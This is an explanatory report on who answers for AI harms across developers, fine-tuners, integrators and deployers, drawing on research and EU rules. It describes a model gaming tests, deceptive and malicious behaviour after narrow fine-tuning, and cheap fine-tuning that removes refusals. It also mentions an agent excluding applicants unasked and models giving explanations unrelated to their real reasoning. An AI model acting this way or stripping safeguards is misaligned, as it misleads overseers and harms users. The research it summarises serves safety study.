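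On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded employees of the leading AI companies to leave. *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He admits that he played down such risks for years so that he could continue the research he loved, and he asks employees whether they are doing the same. He has an interest in their leaving, because LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build safer AI, wants to recruit them.

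Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Employees also worry about who would replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who are frightened by the systems they are building but expect less conscientious people to take over if their companies stop. Coxon saw a more passive attitude, with people accepting the race as inevitable and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

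If Thompson is right, employees cannot escape blame for harm they help cause by arguing that someone else would replace them. The prospect of being replaced can still be a sensible reason to stay if they would do the job better than a successor, but that depends on the job. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses some of the effort that makes models more powerful, whereas the departure of an evaluator may cost it one of the few people able to show that a model is unsafe.

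The events of 2026 give both sides some evidence. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but it decided this only after the Hugging Face incident had harmed outsiders. Some employees objected in public without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. It is unclear how much such statements have changed what the company does.

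The heads of the companies accept much of the criticism but think they can't act on it alone. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that several called for a slowdown in AI development after Coxon's resignation. Bengio noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council, but he thinks they have not done enough about the risks they describe. Benton sees a legal obstacle to a joint slowdown, since companies that agreed to one could face antitrust claims. That is a good reason for governments to permit such agreements, but a company can still give its own staff the authority to stop a dangerous test.

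Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face incident with another group, Redwood Research. METR's evaluators do not depend on a developer for promotion, so they can probably speak more freely than the developer's employees. But they became involved in this incident after the break-in, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had a chance to stop the test two weeks earlier.

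## Who is responsible after a model is fine-tuned?

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI controlled the model, the test and the computers. Fine-tuning usually divides that control. In the hiring case, the developer's safety tests describe the model as it was before the software firm trained it on past hiring decisions.

### Why harmless training can weaken safety

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, as earlier training did, but can work with a fairly small dataset. The legal assistant CoCounsel relied on about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers refined over six months, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025).

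Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the developer's safety training, so a firm that fine-tunes a model to give better legal answers can also change how it responds to dangerous requests. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues first showed this in 2023. After they fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it refused fewer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples was enough to get past a model's safety training. Researchers have since found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in models that process images or sound.

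*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several compatible explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so further training that changes how replies begin can undo much of it. Safe behaviour also seems to depend on a small share of the weights. Because pretraining uses far more data than safety training, a model tends to slip back towards what it learned in pretraining.

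*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that the effect also depends on which harmless examples a firm uses. Two firms could fine-tune the same model on different harmless data and get models that differ in safety, and neither could predict the difference by reading its own data. Repairing the damage afterwards may not fully work. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data lowered the misalignment score of a model's answer about an image from 95 to 55, but the new answer was still judgemental and stereotyped.

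### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals is more likely to help someone who asks for something harmful. Some fine-tuning also makes a model behave badly towards people who asked for nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 (summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, 2026) when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the requests had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

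Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Models fine-tuned on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the request said it was for a security course. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the apparent intention behind them seems to matter. A reviewer who only checked the code for errors would miss this difference.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to something already in the model before fine-tuning. The researchers found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training shared a pattern in the model's internal activity, which they interpret as a persona, a general way of behaving. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues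 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment appears more on some questions than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which ones.

If these results hold up, the developer and the fine-tuner both cause the misbehaviour, because the fine-tuner's data brings out a tendency that the developer's training left in the model. But the evidence is unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, describes the cause of the broad effect as contested. It also notes that measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore tests for eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each fine-tuned model with both the original and a similar model fine-tuned on harmless data.

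The software firm's hiring records are much less uniform than a dataset in which every program has a security flaw, so its ranking model would probably not turn malicious. The firm would still need to test the finished model to find out.

### Two datasets that are harmless apart

Sometimes nobody could find a problem in a dataset by checking that dataset alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that training data with little effect on its own can create a hidden behaviour once someone adds clean data. Earlier research had found that clean data either weakened such behaviour or made little difference.

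In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a harmless trait. They told a model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

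Their explanation is that in the first 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always appear together. Training attributes the German habit to the task, so the habit does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that could explain it. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the copy picks up:

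L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

nₚ is the number of examples from the German-speaking model, and n_c is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean task resembles the other, from 0 to 1. a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close fit to 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't account for why a very large number of examples from the German-speaking model sometimes works without clean data.

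Developers sometimes train a model on examples of a model gaming a test and add an instruction that asks for this, so that the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. In another experiment, a model trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before this training. When 80% of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction it was 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing unusual.

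These experiments used two small language models, an even smaller image classifier and data the researchers constructed, so we don't know how often the effect occurs by accident. But it could plausibly happen in a supply chain. Suppose one of the software firm's customers has favoured young applicants and stores CVs in its own template, while the other customers have hired fairly. The fine-tuned model might learn to prefer young people only when a CV uses that template. There would be nothing wrong with the other customers' data, and the firm's average results might look fine.

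Only the software firm has all the data, so it has to be the one to check the mixture. It could test the model separately on each customer's format. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing source-identifying templates and tags before mixing the data, though they have not tested this.

### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the party that places a model on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third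 of the computing that went into training the original.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

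| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times as much |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Fine-tuning on a company's records | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times less |
| One pass over ten examples of 1,000 tokens | 10,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 500 million times less |

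A modifier who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which our example would reach after about 79 billion tokens of fine-tuning. This threshold is much lower, but still about 800 times what the company in the table used.

The European Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model in ways the original provider could not foresee. A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first, but thought the number might grow.

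The rule is clear, since a firm can do the calculation before it starts training. It also spares small firms the paperwork of a large developer. In an example from the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modestly fine-tunes a model for its customer chatbot has duties only for the chatbot as an AI system. CMS advises such companies to record why their changes fall below the threshold.

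The main weakness is that compute is a poor guide to risk. The last row of the table shows how little compute it would take to fine-tune this model on the ten harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' research, even over many passes. By contrast, a company that trained the model on five trillion tokens of text in other languages might cross the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

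A firm far below the one-third compute threshold has little reason to expect new duties, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes crossing it as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission could still treat a modification that uses less compute as significant, since the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

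It is also unclear who is responsible for a model when its modification falls below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, implies that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though the modifier has no duty to tell the provider what it changed. Providers can address this through contracts that require reports, allow audits or make the modifier cover any fines. The question has become more pressing since the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A fine-tuner below the threshold is not a model provider, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that modifying a whole AI system or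 using it for a new purpose can trigger other duties.

### Measuring the change or asking what the fine-tuner knew

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. They would score both on several broad abilities and add up the differences. If the original scored 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the modified model scored 5, 4, 6 and 2, the distance between them would be 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The researchers regard the distance that makes a model new as a policy choice, so regulators would have to set it.

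Unlike the one-third rule, which measures the amount of training, this approach measures its effect. But a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests could still score 5, 4, 4 and 3, the same scores as before, giving a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to later work. For safety, measuring tendencies is probably more important than measuring abilities.

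*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a possible rule based on what the fine-tuner knows, which would apply only to models that are already regulated. A fine-tuner would take on duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think it had created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had addressed the risk. Unlike the one-third rule, this would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few examples.

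The rule works less well for accidents. A firm that weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data has not knowingly changed any safeguard, and if it never tests the result, it may have no specific reason to worry. The rule could then reward firms for not testing. Regulators could avoid this by treating the published research as a reason to test. Thompson's account of blame supports this approach, since it does not excuse negligent ignorance.

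### Who controls the weights

A firm can fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, or download open weights and fine-tune them itself. With a service, the customer uploads data, and the developer trains the model, hosts it, and charges for both training and use. As Qian and colleagues explain, the customer never receives the weights. The developer can therefore inspect the data, test the new model before the customer uses it, watch for misuse, and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

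When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer may count as the one who modified it. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives API fine-tuning as an example. This seems reasonable, since the developer runs the training and earns money from it.

A fine-tuning service still has to test the resulting model as well as inspect the training data, though, because attackers can disguise harmful data so that each example looks innocent, according to *Safety Offset Learning*. Close monitoring also requires storing more records of what customers do, which in the hiring case would include thousands of people's CVs.

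Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using and changing the old one. Many of the duties that Williams and colleagues consider for developers, such as monitoring modifications and revoking access, would therefore be impractical. A licence can forbid dangerous changes, but it does little to stop violators whom the developer can't identify. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, developers must also let people use and modify the model freely, subject only to proportionate safety restrictions. The exemptions free them from giving technical documentation to authorities and to firms that build on the model, but don't apply to models with systemic risk.

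For open weights, the developer's last effective safety decision is whether to publish them. Research by Lermen and colleagues, cited in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, showed that undoing a model's safety training could cost less than $200. A developer should therefore assume that someone will do it, and judge the release by what the model could do without its refusals. The developer can test this before publication by fine-tuning the model to remove them.

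Open weights also help safety in some ways. Clarke and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on open models, and Hugging Face used one to defend itself in July. A firm that holds the weights can test them as much as it likes without the developer's permission.

### How much the original developer should answer for

The best argument for holding the original developer responsible is that it is in a better position to act than most firms that fine-tune its model. A few large companies train the most capable models, while fine-tuners are numerous, spread around the world and often small. The developer knows more about how it trained the model for safety. It has also had notice since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken that training, so it can test for the problem, warn customers and try to make its safeguards more durable.

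The developer chooses neither the fine-tuner's data nor its purpose, and it cannot test every possible modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to set reliable limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A developer held responsible for every modification might forbid useful ones, which would leave more power with the largest companies. Rules that apply only to developers would also be easy to evade. Williams and colleagues describe how a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do.

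Williams and colleagues conclude that regulation should start with developers and later extend to some fine-tuners if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for severe dangers such as help with weapons, because a developer can check the model for that ability before release. It makes less sense for age bias in hiring, because the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that someone has used it to rank job applicants, while the software firm chose the records and knew what they were for.

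Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is to blame for that. The developer shares some of the blame if it published the model with refusals as the only protection against a serious danger, because it could have expected someone to remove them.

A modest duty for ordinary fine-tuners would be to run the same safety tests before and after training and keep the results. The developer could supply the general tests, as Williams and colleagues recommend, and the fine-tuner could add some for its own use. The software firm might take pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and have both models score them. If the original model already gave older people lower scores, the developer has a fault to fix. If the gap appears only after fine-tuning, the cause is probably the firm's own records or the way it trained on them. These tests would not identify every cause, but they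 would separate the developer's contribution from the firm's better than examining the finished tool alone. The firm would need continued access to the original model. With open weights it can keep a copy, but a customer of a developer's service depends on the developer to keep the old version available.

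## What can integrators and deployers see and control?

In the hiring case, neither the software firm nor the retailer can inspect the developer's training process, but both make many decisions that affect who gets an interview.

An integrator chooses which model to build on and writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every request. It also decides which databases and tools the model can reach and what the product's users see. A deployer chooses the task, supplies the data, sets any options the integrator left open, and decides whether anyone checks the results.

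| Party | What it decides | What it usually cannot see or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm (integrator) | The model, the system prompt, connected tools and data, permissions, the design of the screen | The developer's training data, faults the developer has not disclosed, when the developer changes or withdraws the model, what each retailer does with the list |
| Retailer (deployer) | The task, the settings, the applicants' data, staff and their training, when to stop using the tool | Everything the software firm cannot see about the model, plus the system prompt and the firm's own tests unless the firm shares them |

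Some products give the deployer much more control than this retailer has. The think tank CERRE describes another retailer whose HR department can change how a ranking tool weighs different qualities, lower the cut-off for the shortlist, retrain the tool on the past year's applications and use it for more kinds of job. Any of these could change which groups do well. The vendor can also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which may change every ranking without the retailer doing anything.

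A deployer may not know how its staff use AI. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still rank applicants by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates. The company never decided to use AI for hiring, and managers might find out only if they ask.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm can see little of its supply chain. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with. The retailer knows the software firm and may know which model the tool uses, but it cannot know about the contractor whose workers scored the CV summaries. The developer may know the software firm only as an account that pays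 for requests, and may never hear of the retailer.

Cobbe and colleagues connect the horizon to how these supply chains work. Several firms produce a result together, often without agreeing to and sometimes without knowing of each other. A fault in one firm's service passes into every product that relies on it. If a face-recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, so will the apps built on it, and the app makers may notice only when something odd happens. Testing each component separately doesn't solve this, because the tests may have assumed different conditions.

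The chain can also change from one request to the next. For example, one service might detect a face in a video and send the image to a second company's service, which identifies the person and triggers an alert in a third company's system. If no face appears, the other two companies are not involved. The list of suppliers a deployer makes when it buys a product can therefore be incomplete from the start and soon out of date.

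A few large companies appear in many AI supply chains, sometimes several times in the same one, because they own data centres, sell AI services and run their own products. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues named Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A small software firm depends on such a provider far more than the provider depends on it, so the provider sets the terms. These typically let the provider change or withdraw a service at will, which gives it considerable control over the product after the sale. They also disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the service, leaving the customer responsible for the results.

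Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment, which many AI laws rely on, may be unsuitable for these chains. A proper assessment requires knowing how a model was made and how people will use it, and often no party knows both. This is a serious problem for harms that someone has to foresee, but less so for harms that a deployer can measure. The retailer can compare how often older and younger applicants reach the shortlist even if it knows nothing about the training data, although it would still need the software firm's help to find the cause of any difference.

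Firms can extend their view of the supply chain a little. Providers could ask customers how they intend to use a service, much as banks must under know-your-customer rules, and software can track where data goes. But asking customers reveals only one or two more steps in the chain, and tracking works only if the firms handling the data cooperate.

### Four approved systems and one update

CERRE describes a hypothetical large hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients. Each system has passed its own assessment, and the hospital's clinical information system sends results from one to the next.

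Before an operation, a risk system estimates the patient's chance of dying or having a major complication within 30 days. An anaesthesia system takes this estimate into account when it suggests drug doses. After the operation, a ward monitor tracks the patient's vital signs and raises the alarm sooner for patients with high risk scores and later for those with low ones, which spares nurses many false alarms. A bed-management system uses the monitor's results to help staff decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

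The risk system's vendor then releases a routine update that it had declared in advance. It has recalibrated the model on a larger, more recent group of patients, and the estimates for elderly people are now more accurate. But the ward monitor's vendor tested its product with the old scores, so the monitor may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

CERRE gives no figures, but an invented example shows how a better estimate could do harm. Suppose the monitor uses its more sensitive setting for anyone with a risk score of 10% or above. The old risk system overestimated the danger to older patients and put 300 in every 1,000 above that line. The updated system puts 180 above it, so 120 patients move to the less sensitive setting. Suppose 12 of them deteriorate, and that the sensitive setting catches 90% of such cases in time while the other catches 70%. Correcting the overestimate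 then lowers the expected number caught from 10.8 to 8.4.

Hardly anyone would notice two or three extra late alarms per 1,000 older patients, because nurses already saw late alarms now and then. The risk system's vendor would see only that its estimates had improved, and might not know that another product used them. The monitor's vendor would see no change in its own software, and could notice that fewer patients now arrived with high scores only if the hospital sent that data back. Whoever approved the systems had reviewed each one separately.

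The hospital's IT staff have the best chance of catching the problem, because they can see all four connections. They could run the old and new versions of the risk system on last month's patients and count how many crossed the 10% threshold. They would notice a fall from 300 to 180 at once, long before anyone could detect the late alarms. To run this test, they would need warning of the update, access to both versions, and confirmation from the monitor vendor that 10% was the threshold that mattered. CERRE notes that the EU's AI Act has little detail on who must tell whom about such changes.

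The hospital became an integrator as well as a deployer when it connected the four products, though perhaps no one there thought of it that way. It is reasonable to expect the hospital to check those connections. But it cannot check them if vendors update their products without warning, so a vendor whose scores feed other systems should announce updates in advance and keep the old version running for a while.

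### Getting the fault fixed

Even after the hospital finds a fault, it may have trouble getting anyone to deal with it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses. Recourse stops the harm. Repair corrects it and tries to return the injured party to their earlier position. Reparation compensates for the damage, and prevention keeps the harm from occurring. Each response must be technically and legally possible, and the parties whose help it needs must agree to help or be forced to.

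Their example is also a hypothetical one from medicine. A dictation service turns doctors' speech into text in patients' electronic records. Another company's model uses the records to predict who is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The dictation company releases an update that improves accuracy overall but makes more mistakes with a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis predictions become less reliable in some hospitals, and doctors respond less to high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may never have heard of the dictation service.

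Hopkins and colleagues compare what could happen next in three kinds of market. In a vertically integrated market, one company supplies the whole chain and competes with others that do the same. In a horizontally integrated market, one company makes all the models, while the records platform and the hospitals remain independent. In a free market, many separate companies compete at every stage.

| Response | Vertically integrated | Horizontally integrated | Free market |
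|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The hospital may have to replace the whole system, which is expensive. | The hospital may have to give up both models because they come as a bundle. | The hospital can easily change sepsis models, but the new one may use the same dictation service. |
| Repair | The supplier can find the fault by comparing versions, but it sets its own priorities. | The supplier can run the same comparison but has less competition to push it. | The sepsis company may be unable to trace or correct a fault in someone else's product. |
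| Reparation | The hospital can sue and point to rivals' standards, but it sees little of how the system works. | The hospital can sue but has little bargaining power. | Refunds and discounts are likely, but a lawsuit depends on tracing the fault. |
| Prevention | The supplier can test every update across the whole chain. | The records platform can spot harmful changes if the other parties cooperate. | Companies have reason to agree on common standards, but may not know who else is in the chain. |

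The hospital can therefore switch suppliers most easily when control of the chain is divided among more companies, which is also when the cause of a problem is hardest to find. When one company controls more of the chain, it can find the cause, but the hospital has less power to make it act. The independent records platform may be the most useful party because it can observe both how the models behave and what happens to patients. The software firm in the hiring case could do something similar by collecting shortlisting results from all its retailers and comparing them after each update.

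Hopkins and colleagues worked from existing research and company information, without interviews or fieldwork, and real markets mix these types. Their comparison is more useful for deciding what to ask of a supplier than for predicting what the supplier will do. The underlying problem has occurred at least in ordinary software, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left millions of travellers stranded in July 2024.

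### Products that act on their own

Integrators and deployers can foresee even less when the product is an agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes goal autonomy, the freedom to choose an aim, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. The person using an agent keeps goal autonomy and gives the agent solution autonomy. The agent can then change its plan as it goes, bring in other agents, send messages and make payments.

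Suppose the software firm turns its ranking tool into an agent, and the retailer tells it to fill 40 vacancies by the end of the month. The agent might use another company's voice agent to phone applicants, drop everyone who doesn't answer within a day, and send the rejections. People who work night shifts would lose out. The retailer chose the goal, but nobody at the retailer or the software firm chose to exclude these applicants.

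*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that agents undermine the usual regulatory assumption that the party held responsible knows the risks and can control them. Deployers already miss many risks that come from their suppliers, and an agent adds more by choosing its own steps. Deployers can't reliably find out what happened by asking the agent afterwards, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

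An employer can't predict everything its employees do either, but it is still responsible for much of it. The comparison is useful but limited, because managers have a lifetime's experience of how people behave, whereas an agent may take risks that no employee would consider. It may also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

Integrators and deployers may be unable to predict an agent's steps, but they can still limit which steps it is able to take. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that a policy of reviewing decisions afterwards is not enough, and that firms need technical limits on what an agent can do. The software firm could let its agent draft rejections but not send them, and deny it access to other agents, though the retailer would then lose some of the time it hoped to save. Both firms knowingly decide how much freedom to give the agent, so they can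 fairly be held responsible for that decision even if the agent's actions surprise them.

Firms that use agents, like fine-tuners who never test their models, may benefit from not looking for problems, because close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator could use against them. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating poor monitoring as a fault in itself and being more lenient with firms that find and report their own problems.

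### The moral crumple zone

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve what the product proposes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of that mention.

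The overseer may end up protecting the system's makers more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to shield the driver. Here, the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish starts with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and it was the driver who then faced possible criminal charges.

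Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed directly how much was left, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two days earlier, a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and no indicator showed this either. Managers had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

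Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to blaming only them, because designers had decided what the operators could see and managers had tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks. Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they cannot show how often overseers become scapegoats.

Recent experiments help show how much control overseers have. The European Commission's research centre had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), they were equally likely to follow either. An earlier note from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice, so they weren't simply obeying the AI. They apparently couldn't tell good advice from bad, which is what an overseer most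 needs to do.

Other results on whether people correct an AI's bias are more mixed. *BiasLab* (2026), a test of bias in language models, cites a study in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. Without the advice, they chose equally across groups. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by contrast, recruiters corrected part of a recruiting system's gender bias. On a measure where higher is fairer, the system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the recommendations scored slightly higher, at 0.813.

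In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong after a run of correct ones, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients that found no such effect. Notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is also consistent with doctors paying the chatbot little attention.

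Elish's idea therefore needs some adjustment. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed, whereas the radiologists had the image in front of them and still followed a wrong suggestion. The radiologists have a weaker excuse, but a hospital that knows about automation bias should expect such mistakes and plan for them.

Whether oversight works also depends on much that the overseer can't control. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that showing its reasons does not reliably help. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations settled for weaker evidence than people who did not, but both groups performed equally well, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The integrator designs the screen the overseer uses,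 and the deployer sets the workload. A recruiter who must approve 500 rejections in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If a bad rejection gets through, the retailer that set the workload is more to blame than the recruiter.

These studies measure decisions, so they don't show how often employers, courts or newspapers single out the overseer for blame. A retailer could reduce that risk by recording what each recruiter could see, how long they had to decide and whether they had the authority to overrule the tool.

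### The case for holding deployers responsible

There is also a strong case for holding deployers responsible. A ranking model harms applicants only when someone uses it to decide whom to interview, and the retailer chose to use it that way. The retailer knows the jobs, the applicants and what happens to people at the bottom of the list, and it bought the tool to save money. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that organisations mostly adopt AI to cut costs, work more efficiently or do something new. A firm that saves money by using AI can reasonably spend some of it on checks.

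Deployers may also find it convenient to plead ignorance of how a system works. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and its demands for repayment did lasting damage. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its results. Otherwise an organisation could escape responsibility by buying a system that nobody there understood.

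Deployers can also affect the size of a harm without changing the model, for example through the cut-off score they choose. Suppose the tool's scores average 50 for younger applicants and 48 for older ones, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the retailer interviews everyone who scores above 50, it selects 50% of the younger applicants and about 42% of the older ones, so an older applicant's chance is 84% of a younger one's. If it interviews only those who score above 70, it selects 2.3% and 1.4%, and the older applicant's chance falls to 61% of the younger one's.

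Evidence from medicine also suggests that the deployer's choices matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which GPT-4 did well on diagnostic cases alone but did not significantly improve the reasoning of doctors who had access to it. Other studies suggest larger benefits when doctors receive training or when the AI is part of a well-planned workflow, both of which are controlled by the hospital rather than the model's developer.

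The main difficulty is how much deployers vary. A national retailer can hire analysts and bargain with its supplier, but a shop with six employees can only accept the contract or refuse it. According to the legal site Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, rules aimed at a single party will probably be insufficient and unfair, and rules aimed at the largest providers could protect those providers from new competitors. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators still turn to the deployer first, but that suppliers share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

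That seems right for most uses, but a deployer's share of responsibility should also depend on whether the harm would show up in its own records. With the cut-off at 70, about 114 of 5,000 younger applicants and 70 of 5,000 older ones would get interviews. That gap is too large to be chance, and the retailer could find it with a spreadsheet if it knew applicants' rough ages. It would have no good excuse for not looking, whatever a court might later decide about compensation. The hospital's two or three extra late alarms per 1,000 older patients could stay hidden for years, so those patients depend much more on the vendor announcing its update.

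## What duties do laws give each party?

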